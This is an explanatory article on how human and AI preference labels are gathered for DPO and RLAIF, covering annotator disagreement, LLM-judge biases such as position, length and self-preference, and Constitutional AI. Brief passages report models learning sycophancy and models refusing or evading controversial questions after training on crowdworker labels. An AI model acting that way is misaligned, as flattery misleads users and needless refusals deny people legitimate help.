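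Unclear instructions are harder to detect because each annotator may still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Asking the same person again won't reveal the difference, so researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the instructions or compare response patterns across groups. The prompt can also be ambiguous. When a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program, the model described itself as a server in one answer and displayed a command prompt in another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 20% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.

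Disagreements more often involved differences in taste than errors in the answers. Length or level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, and the researchers who classified the disagreements agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

People can prefer different answers because of their values as well as their tastes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples matched to each country's population. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The team had picked three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a known difference in values, such as traditional versus secular. Preferences varied widely within every country. Clearer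 instructions could make people with different preferences give the same label, but only by requiring some of them to set their own preference aside.

### What a majority vote discards

Researchers need several people's choices on the same pair, and some information about those people, to see which preferences a vote discards. PRISM has information about its 1,500 participants but only one person's choices for each prompt. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. It also includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for each of its five countries.

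Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One answer offers comfort through faith, and the other is secular. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer the secular answer. A majority vote marks it as chosen, just as it would if all ten had preferred it. The final label also doesn't record who the other four were. If they were the only religious annotators in the group, the label overrides a preference that they shared, and nobody can tell this from a dataset that contains only the final label.

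Losing the vote count also changes the DPO loss. If training uses all ten choices as separate labels, the loss for this pair alone is lowest when the modelled probability that the secular answer is preferred is 60%, a margin of about 0.41. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, predicted a gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when no annotator dissented from the majority, and still predicted a gap of 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Keeping the dissenting votes by training on every individual label didn't solve this.

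The majority label also depends on which annotators are included. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study doesn't show whether removing these annotators would produce a better model.

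If annotators aren't shown the kind of answer they prefer, no method of combining their votes can recover that preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled answers in sets of four, each set from one of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. An AI judge classified the answers, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

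### Biases that annotators share

A bias that most annotators share doesn't show up as disagreement. The best-known example is length, and Lambert says human preference data often favours longer answers. In Wu's tests, a reward model trained on the uncorrupted HH-RLHF labels gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.16, although this measures the labels only indirectly. HelpSteer3's tie rule favours shorter answers. About 31% of the HelpSteer3 annotators' justifications contain a word related to length or detail, but the count doesn't show which length they preferred. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a large share of the disagreements were about length, so an average preference for long answers can hide many people who dislike them.

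Some formatting bias comes from the labelling instructions. NVIDIA asked HelpSteer3 annotators to generally prefer answers that are easier to read because of suitable paragraphs, lists or tables, so a model trained on their labels may learn to use more lists. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, which labelling instructions often fail to address.

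Annotators for HelpSteer3 hardly favoured either side of the screen, with an average score of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. The choice of vendor may have mattered more. Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer clearly better, while scores from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Much of this difference disappears when developers keep only the sign of each score for DPO, which shows the preferred answer.

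Two other suspected biases are hard to isolate with ordinary preference data. To measure a preference for confident tone, researchers need pairs of answers that state the same facts, one confidently and the other cautiously. To measure a preference for answers that agree with the annotator, they need to know what the annotator believed before reading the answers. NVIDIA's form doesn't record this, and an annotator's age or country is a poor substitute for their opinion on the question.

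### What annotators are for

Whether developers should discard a dissenting label depends on why they asked people for labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. His analysis also applies to DPO.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has misjudged what they want, and the designers can overrule even a unanimous panel. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff.

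When preference labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. On factual questions, such as whether a drug dose is correct, competent people should converge, so low agreement is a warning and the majority view among experts is a reasonable guide. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of the answer. Developers should then recruit a representative group and record how it divided, for example six to four, because removing the outliers would misrepresent the community.

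When annotators are treated as an authority, they have some right to decide how the model behaves, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative panel and a developer that agrees to be bound by its decisions. The annotators' disagreements are ordinary political ones and give no reason to suspect an error. A majority vote may settle them, but developers have to defend the vote as fair, which is harder if the same minority always loses.

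Coyne argues that researchers often mix these roles in published projects without noticing. InstructGPT's annotators were told to look for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear whose standard they should apply. He thinks this vagueness may partly explain why agreement is often low. A company can also claim that representatives of the public shaped its model while removing annotators who disagree with the company. Coyne warns that this makes the company look less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is.

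HelpSteer3-Preference seems to combine extension, in which annotators apply the developer's standards, with evidence about facts. It gives annotators detailed rules for ranking answers, but it also uses specialists and fact-checking. Its filters make sense when an annotator has missed a factual error, but they are harder to justify when people disagree about how long an answer should be, because the discarded scores may show what some users want. Community Alignment is better suited to studying such differences because it keeps individual choices. However, its annotators have authority in Coyne's sense only if a developer commits to following their choices.

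Coyne recommends separate labels for separate questions. Designers could decide the model's tone, experts could check facts, a representative sample of people could report what they find offensive, and a panel with authority could settle how the model handles political controversies. This would cost more than asking which answer is better overall, and someone would still have to decide how much each label counts. Coyne accepts that his proposal doesn't solve this problem, but notes that a single overall label already contains an unstated weighting.

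## How does a language model produce a preference label, and where does it err?

An LLM judge usually gives one overall verdict too, but developers can tell it in the prompt how much each criterion should count. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that gives factual accuracy 30% of the weight, the requested format 25%, clarity 20%, engagement with the user 15% and the handling of ambiguity 10%. The judge could reply only "A", "B" or "tie", so its output doesn't show whether it followed those percentages.

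### From four answers to one pair

Recipes differ in detail and some skip a step, but the full procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy, or a pool of other models, writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The judge receives the prompt, the answers and written criteria.
3. The judge either compares two answers or gives each answer a score.
4. If the judge saw several answers together, it judges them again in the opposite order.
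5. The developer averages the two results, or keeps only the verdicts that came out the same both times.
6. A high-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and a low-scoring answer the rejected one.
7. The developer discards pairs with only a small gap between the scores.

For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues told the judge to score helpfulness by usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity, and not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before the final answer. If several answers tied for last place, up to two of them became rejected answers, so one prompt could yield two pairs. For safety pairs, the best answer had to score at least 4 out of 5 and beat the worst by at least one point.

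Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Answer A explains that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature and suggests freezing the loaf. B gives the same explanation without the advice. C attributes the staling to dry air, and D states that the fridge makes no difference. The judge reads all four answers together and scores each from 1 to 10, then scores them again in reverse order.

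| Answer | Score, order A to D | Score, order D to A | Average | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 210 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 150 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 120 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 160 |

A and D each score two points higher when listed first than when listed last, and averaging evens this out. A beats D in both orders. The pair also passes LLM-jp-4's filters for helpfulness, because A scores at least 7, leads by at least 2 points and is only 1.31 times as long as D. A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one.

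DPO then trains on those two texts and the label, without using the scores or answers B and C. The prompt would have produced no pair if all four averages had been between 7 and 8, or if the best answer had scored 5. Prompts that the policy always answers well or always answers badly therefore contribute little. The gap filter makes the labels more reliable, since only a large error could reverse a four-point lead, but it also removes close comparisons that might have taught the policy a finer distinction.

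### Soft labels and reasoning before the verdict

A judge's written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was, but developers can recover some of this information if they can see the judge's output probabilities. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ended the judge's prompt where the next token should be "1" or "2", for the first or second answer, and read off the probability of each. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.14, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a soft label of 0.8 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second. If the same first answer gets only 0.4 when it is shown second, its average over both orders is 0.6.

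Lee and colleagues used soft labels to train a reward model. Standard DPO needs one winner per pair, so it treats labels of 0.6 and 0.99 alike. For a label of 0.6, a developer can change this by including the pair in the loss twice, with the preferred answer as the winner at weight 0.6 and the other answer as the winner at weight 0.4. The loss is then lowest at a margin of about 0.41, the same as for a pair on which annotators split six to four. However, a judge's 60% reflects its own uncertainty and may be a poor estimate of the share of people who would choose that answer.

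The judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a preference. Lee and colleagues asked the model for an explanation, added it to the prompt, and then read off the probabilities. With their simplest instructions, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% for harmlessness. Reasoning helped less, or not at all, when the instructions were already detailed.

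Other additions could make the labels worse. Giving the judge eight worked examples cut its agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging over several sampled explanations also lowered agreement.

The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. On summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. But size does not reliably predict agreement across model families. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B agreed with the human labels in one test set 70.1% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, agreed 64.8% of the time.

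### Which model does the judging

The most common arrangement uses an outside judge that is stronger than the policy. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is the early example. GPT-4 read four answers in one prompt and rated how well each followed the instructions, on a scale that defined every score. A 1 meant the answer had nothing to do with the request, and a 5 meant it met every requirement. An answer got a 3 if it achieved the user's goal but ignored the restrictions, or the reverse. GPT-4 also critiqued the answers using a separate template.

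Language models have only recently become reliable enough to label preferences. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo weren't reliable enough to supervise other models and that the ability appeared with GPT-4.

The policy can also judge its own answers. In self-rewarding training, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, one model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them using a judging prompt. DPO trains the model on preference pairs built from these scores, and the improved model writes and judges the next batch. Some later methods also train the model to judge better by having it compare its own verdicts. Self-judging removes the need for a stronger model, but the same error can affect both the answers and the scores. If the policy has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write that answer and score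 it highly.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that self-judging can still help. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The experiment used reinforcement learning on the judge's scores, not DPO. The judge also stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the result doesn't show what happens over many rounds in which the judge changes too.

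In a third arrangement, online AI feedback, an LLM judge labels the policy's new answers in every round of online DPO. The judge can be an outside model or the policy itself.

In a small comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, repeated rounds of DPO made little difference compared with training on one batch of labels. Qwen3-32B judged 16 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 1,000 prompts, far fewer prompts than the six-figure datasets in published recipes. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, one batch scored 48.8 and repeated rounds scored 49.3, but scores varied by about half a point between runs. Qwen3-8B had scored 49.2 before any training on these labels, so neither version clearly improved it.

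### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. Lambert estimates less than $0.01 for a model such as GPT-4o and $1 to $10 or more for a person. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 150,000 labels would cost $9,000 from a model and about $100,000 from people. At Lambert's, they would cost less than $1,500 from a model and at least $150,000 from people.

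Judging every pair in both orders roughly doubles the number of calls to the model. Human labeling also takes more work when several annotators judge each pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, which used three to five people per pair. AI labels cost so much less than human labels that a developer can afford to repeat them and filter out most of them.

### How often judges agree with people

A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Several studies from 2026 measured both, on tasks that range from nearly factual to highly subjective. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* had people and judges score whether two records refer to the same thing. *EUDAIMONIA* had them decide whether an answer contained a specified kind of violation, and *Framing the Narrative* had them rate the stance a text takes. In *Persona-Guided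 LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, they chose the dialogue that would satisfy the user more, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, they chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

| Task | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Kappa 0.74 to 0.87, depending on the judge | Kappa 0.90 |
| Spotting a specified violation | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
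| Rating a text's stance | Correlation 0.85, panel against panel | Correlation 0.77, between individuals |
| More satisfying dialogue, ties left out | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| More satisfying dialogue, ties included | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| More persuasive argument | 72.0%, against the majority | 56.0%, between individuals |

Judges agree with people most often when the question is narrow. They agree less often on the subjective tasks, but still seem to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. This is partly an artefact of comparing the judge with a group. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 75% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), but a majority of three will be right on about 84%. A judge exactly as accurate as one annotator would agree with that majority 67% of the time and appear better than a person.

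*STATe-of-Thoughts* uses a fairer test. It sets one annotator aside and checks how often that annotator and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with them at least as often as the excluded annotator did.

The dialogue study compared the judges with individuals, so the majority effect can't explain its result. Judges may be less erratic than individual annotators. In the same example, a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with a single annotator on 70% of pairs, more than another annotator would. In the dialogue study, Gemma 4 called a tie on only 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini on 7.4%, while people did so in 22% of their ratings. A judge used to label DPO data may therefore confidently prefer one response in many pairs where people see no difference.

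A judge can also agree well with people overall but poorly on some kinds of cases. In the record-matching study, the judges' scores correlated closely with people's overall, but among true matches alone, with one type of prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.41. The judges could tell matches from non-matches but were much worse at reproducing people's finer distinctions among matches. A preference judge could have the same problem when comparing two good answers.

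Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt. In *HRLAIF* (2024), an AI labeller matched manual labels on 78% of open questions but did notably worse in some other categories, mainly because it had trouble telling which answer was more helpful.

In Lee and colleagues' best result on summaries, the AI judge agreed with the human annotator 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which probably made its task easier.

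The choice of judge can change many labels even if every judge agrees reasonably well with people. *MindTailor* (2026) compared three judges on answers that offer emotional support. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of items. With ties excluded, agreement rose to between 82% and 91%, so switching from one judge to another would still have changed 9% to 18% of the clear verdicts.

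### Position and length

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The rule understates the bias in human data, because annotators share some biases. It is more accurate about AI data, because many of an AI judge's known errors skew in a consistent direction.

A judge has position bias if the order of the answers changes its verdict. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites work in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Lee and colleagues found the bias especially in smaller judges. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, but its effect depends on how the developer combines the results. If an answer gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second, averaging gives 0.6, a weak label in its favour, while keeping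 only consistent verdicts removes the pair.

The second method gives cleaner labels but tends to discard close pairs, where even a small position bias can change the winner. Neither method affects the model's preference for features of the answer itself, such as length or style, because these stay the same when the order changes.

Scoring each answer alone avoids position bias but risks a different inconsistency. Yang and colleagues describe judges that score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. A developer who uses only one of the two methods won't notice the contradiction.

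Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer answers that are no better. Developers try to limit it through the judge's instructions or by filtering the pairs. The prompt from *Voting with the Graph* includes an instruction not to be misled by format or length. LLM-jp-4 limits the ratio between the two answers' lengths, and Olmo 3 limits the difference to 100 tokens, so neither filter depends on the judge following instructions. However, both filters would keep a pair with a chosen answer of 290 tokens and a rejected one of 200. If the longer answer was chosen in most of the remaining pairs only because of its length, the labels still favour length. The filters also remove pairs in which the longer answer was better.

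A developer can also train the judge against these biases. Yang and colleagues did this in three stages. They first taught the judge to follow written criteria. They then used DPO on pairs of judgements to teach it to ignore changes in the answers' order, length, formatting and other features that did not affect meaning. Finally, they rewarded consistency between its scores and comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the DPO stage it reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other stages. This kind of training covers only the biases its designers thought to include.

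### A preference for related models

Judges tend to favour their own text, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that the bias extends to models trained on the judge's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model to imitate each set. The same three models then judged the students' answers against each other.

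The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests when its teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%, and 60% is a relative gain of 20% over that average. Li and colleagues average the two students' gains to get the score. For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on which models the researchers pair.

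The effect weakened as the judge and teacher became less closely related. A natural precaution would be to use a newer or larger model from the teacher's series as the judge. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers and GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and the score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%.

The experiment most relevant to DPO found the least leakage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written data, took two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini label the pairs and then applied DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%. They attribute the lower score to the learning method, but the experiment also changed what the students learned from. The earlier students had imitated whole answers by the judge, while the DPO students received only its choices. A label carries much less of a judge's style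 than an answer does, which may explain much of the drop.

Style and format seem to cause a large part of the leakage. In one test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges didn't appear to recognise their students, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify the students' answers. The answers were still distinguishable, as a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on programming and writing.

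Thomson Reuters dealt with this by keeping models from the judge's family out of the pool of answers. This works only if the developer knows how the models are related, and most companies don't disclose what they trained on. It also doesn't help if the policy learned from the judge, as in LLM-jp-4, whose models had imitated gpt-oss-120b before gpt-oss-120b judged them. All four answers to a prompt came from the same policy, so the judge couldn't favour one model over another, but it could still favour the answer that sounded most like its own.

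Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge's verdicts, using human-labelled comparisons that involved models trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured these models than their opponents. The difference was 17.8 without any correction. Telling the judge to avoid the bias gave 18.3, paraphrasing the answers gave 18.7, and having the judge reason first gave 15.6. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the scores using a separate set of examples, reduced the difference to 7.3. That still left more than a third of the bias, and a developer would need suitable examples for each new judge.

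### Verdicts that go in a circle

A judge can prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cycles by having judges compare every pair in sets of four answers, which takes six comparisons per set. They found at least one cycle in 5% to 9% of the sets, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These are percentages of sets, not of individual comparisons.

Cycles reveal only some of a judge's random errors. If the true order is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to put B above A, its verdicts still form a consistent ranking of B, A, C. If its only mistake is to put C above A, the verdicts form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

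More decisive prompts produced more cycles, because a judge that declares fewer ties gives more verdicts that can contradict each other. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, one prompt gave 85.7% accuracy and cycles in 6.7% of sets, while another gave 76.8% accuracy and cycles in 2.3%, so choosing the prompt with fewer cycles would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

To address this, the team finds a ranking that fits most of the verdicts and drops those that contradict it. Each answer's score is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In simulations with purely random errors, 85% of the dropped verdicts were wrong, compared with about 20% if verdicts were dropped at random. Using the cleaned scores as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a model's Arena-Hard result from 51.6 to 52.9, a modest gain given that results varied by about a point between runs. The same ranking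 could supply the best and worst answers for a DPO pair, although the team didn't test this.

Dropping contradictory verdicts can't correct a systematic bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will rank any four answers of different lengths without a cycle. Scoring answers one at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because scores always form an order, even if the judge's direct comparisons would contradict it.

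Some cycles may also reflect a real conflict between criteria. One answer might be more accurate than a second, the second clearer than a third, and the third more imaginative than the first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then discard a valid preference.

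## When does DPO on AI labels count as RLAIF, and what do people still decide?

DPO on AI labels counts as RLAIF if the term means any preference training in which a model supplies the labels, but not if the term also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm, which DPO doesn't use. Researchers use both meanings, so a reader can't tell from the term alone how they trained a model.

### A name for the labels or for the algorithm

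Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF. A language model compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned from its choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy to score higher. DPO appeared a year later, so the original definition leaves open whether RLAIF includes methods that use AI labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

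Some researchers name the method after the source of its labels. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a small model's Chinese writing less formulaic. An LLM judge compared pairs of the model's outputs, and Qian used its verdicts directly for DPO, without a reward model, under the heading "Judge-Driven RLAIF". *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the source of the feedback as the key difference between RLHF and RLAIF. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues say that RLAIF can use AI labels either to train a reward model or to optimise the policy directly.

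Other sources use the term RLAIF more narrowly. In *LLM Post-Training* (2025), it means training a reward model on AI labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RLAIF, which replaces human comparisons, and DPO, which removes the reward model, as separate directions beyond PPO. Coyne calls RLAIF "distinct from RLHF and DPO", but the only difference he describes is that a language model, rather than people, ranks the answers. That difference separates RLAIF from DPO only when people label the DPO data.

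*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "learning from AI feedback" (LAIF) for both reinforcement learning and DPO. In an appendix, it reserves "RLAIF" for training with an online algorithm such as PPO, but the public repository for the paper's DPO code is called "dpo-rlaif".

RLAIF can also include methods without preference labels. In direct RLAIF, which Lee and colleagues proposed, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and then rescaled. This avoids relying on a fixed reward model to score unfamiliar answers.

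*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines RLAIF as AI feedback grounded in a constitution, a set of principles that people have written. GPT-4's labels for Zephyr would probably not meet this definition, because GPT-4 worked from rating scales. Lambert instead treats Constitutional AI as part of a larger family of AI feedback methods.

The source of the labels and the training algorithm vary independently:

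| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from people** | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | DPO on human labels, as in Llama 3 |
| **Labels from a language model** | RLAIF in most usages, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiments | RLAIF only if the name refers to the labels, as in Zephyr and Qian's experiment |

A reader needs to know both where the labels came from and which algorithm was trained on them. Sharma and colleagues trained a Mistral model with PPO and with DPO, using the same pairs and GPT-4 labels. PPO raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, by at most 3.4 points, while DPO raised it by 14.4. They suspect that a limited computing budget held PPO back, so the result is weak evidence about which algorithm is better in general. But a reader who knew only that the model had learned from AI feedback couldn't have predicted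 which gain it made.

The two rows of the table also overlap. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF already uses AI supervision in a sense, because a model trained on human labels, rather than a person, scores the policy's answers. If such a reward model labels pairs for DPO, the labels are AI-generated but still based on human preferences.

### The judge's preferences become the target

Liu and colleagues describe the statistical change as a substitution:

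$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer the first answer, and the right side is the probability that the judge does. The DPO loss keeps its form, but it now leads to a different policy. If $p$ is the labeller's probability of preferring $y_1$, and the policy could fit each pair separately, the loss would be lowest at

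$$\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. Training on labels from people then gives a target margin of 0.85. If the judge picks A 90% of the time, training on its labels raises the target to 2.20, so the policy learns a much stronger preference for A. If the judge picks A only 40% of the time, the target is −0.41 and the policy learns to favour B.

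A gap between the two probabilities isn't always a mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and models trained on their labels often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would decline harmful requests but explain why. Copying the old human labels more accurately would have worked against this goal, so they needed to change the preference itself.

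### Constitutional AI, step by step

Constitutional AI has a supervised phase (steps 1 to 4) and a reinforcement learning phase (steps 5 to 8):

1. The researchers start with a model that they have trained through RLHF to be helpful, without any training to avoid harm.
2. The model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
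3. An instruction tells the model to criticise its answer, and another tells it to rewrite the answer. The wifi answer becomes a warning that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The cycle runs four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
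5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A judge receives the prompt, both answers and a randomly drawn principle for comparing them. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two options become a soft label.
7. The researchers train a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 of these AI labels and 135,296 human labels.
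8. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 4 toward answers that the preference model scores highly.

The human labels in step 7 compare answers for helpfulness and make up 43% of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues removed human labels only for harmlessness. They expected that AI labels could replace the helpfulness labels too, but left this for later work.

A developer could replace steps 7 and 8 with DPO on the labelled pairs. However, standard DPO can't use soft labels, which gave much better results than hard ones in the original experiments. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave the best results, because without a limit the policy learned to give more extreme answers. These findings come from reinforcement learning and may not carry over fully to DPO, but they are a reason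 to consider weighting the labels.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI labels less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test instructions favoured the models trained on AI labels. The older human labels came from workers who had simply chosen the more harmless answer. Workers in the new tests were told to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and avoiding evasion was one of the aims of the new method. The result shows that the method met its designers' aims, but it doesn't show how people would have labelled the data under the new instructions.

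Too much training also made some models overly harsh and led some to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

### Where human decisions remain

People wrote the principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way for research. They rewrote some when the trained model sounded too accusatory, and the new wording seemed to help. They developed the method partly so that researchers could make changes like this by editing a principle and rerunning the AI judge, instead of collecting new human comparisons, possibly thousands of them.

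A list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, but it doesn't fully describe the preferences that end up in them. Two designers could agree on the "wise, ethical" principle and still disagree about which answer it favours. Coyne argues that choosing the principles extends the designers' own judgement. The judge then applies its own understanding of the words, which it learned from its training text and which may reflect common opinion, moral argument or both.

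Adding more principles made the rewritten answers more varied, which helped the later training stage explore different kinds of answer, but it didn't improve their harmlessness scores. Drawing a different principle for each comparison also made the preference model more robust than using a single principle throughout.

The choice of prompts also matters, because a principle affects only the situations in the data. People wrote 42,496 (23%) of the harmful prompts by trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and a language model wrote the rest after seeing examples. People also wrote all 135,296 prompts for the helpfulness data.

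The judge may carry earlier human preferences into its labels. When Bai and colleagues asked the judge to reason before giving a verdict, they used the helpful model from step 1, so people's views on helpfulness could affect its harmlessness labels. For verdicts without reasoning, they used a pretrained model that had received no human feedback. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 judges that had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. A judge therefore doesn't have to be trained with RLHF, but people still wrote or selected the worked examples in some of both teams' prompts.

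Finally, people decide how to test the judge. Before relying on AI labels, Anthropic's researchers wrote pairs of answers and marked the better answer in each. Models got well over 90% of the first 221 pairs right, so the team wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms. These tests measured the judges against the researchers' view of what was helpful, honest and harmless.

Qian used 16 catch trials, which are test pairs with a known answer, to check whether the judge could tell human writing from a model's. The judge needed to get at least 75% right and got all 16. The training pairs were harder to tell apart, because both answers came from one small model. Two separate runs of the judge labelled each training pair with the answers in opposite orders, and agreed on 307 of 382 pairs. Both runs used the same judge model, so they probably share its biases. Qian acknowledges that the study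 didn't confirm how well the judge's preferences match people's.

These checks matter more as people read fewer answers. Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release a model whose behaviour nobody has properly observed. It may also mean that fewer people have to spend their working day provoking a model into offensive replies.

### Who writes the principles

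Companies now publish much longer specifications than Anthropic's original lists. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. These rankings are AI preference labels regardless of the training algorithm. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024 as guidance for researchers and human trainers working on RLHF, and said it would also explore how far models could learn from the document directly.

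A written specification can guide human or AI labellers. Thomson Reuters, for example, gave its Public AI Constitution to both experts and models. We therefore can't tell who or what applied a company's constitution to the training pairs just from knowing that it has one.

The designers don't have to write the principles. Bai and colleagues thought that a larger set of stakeholders should develop them in future. Coyne describes a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, in which the developers select an outside group that is representative, or has some other claim to legitimacy, and the group chooses the principles. The judge then extends the group's views, rather than the designers', to new cases.

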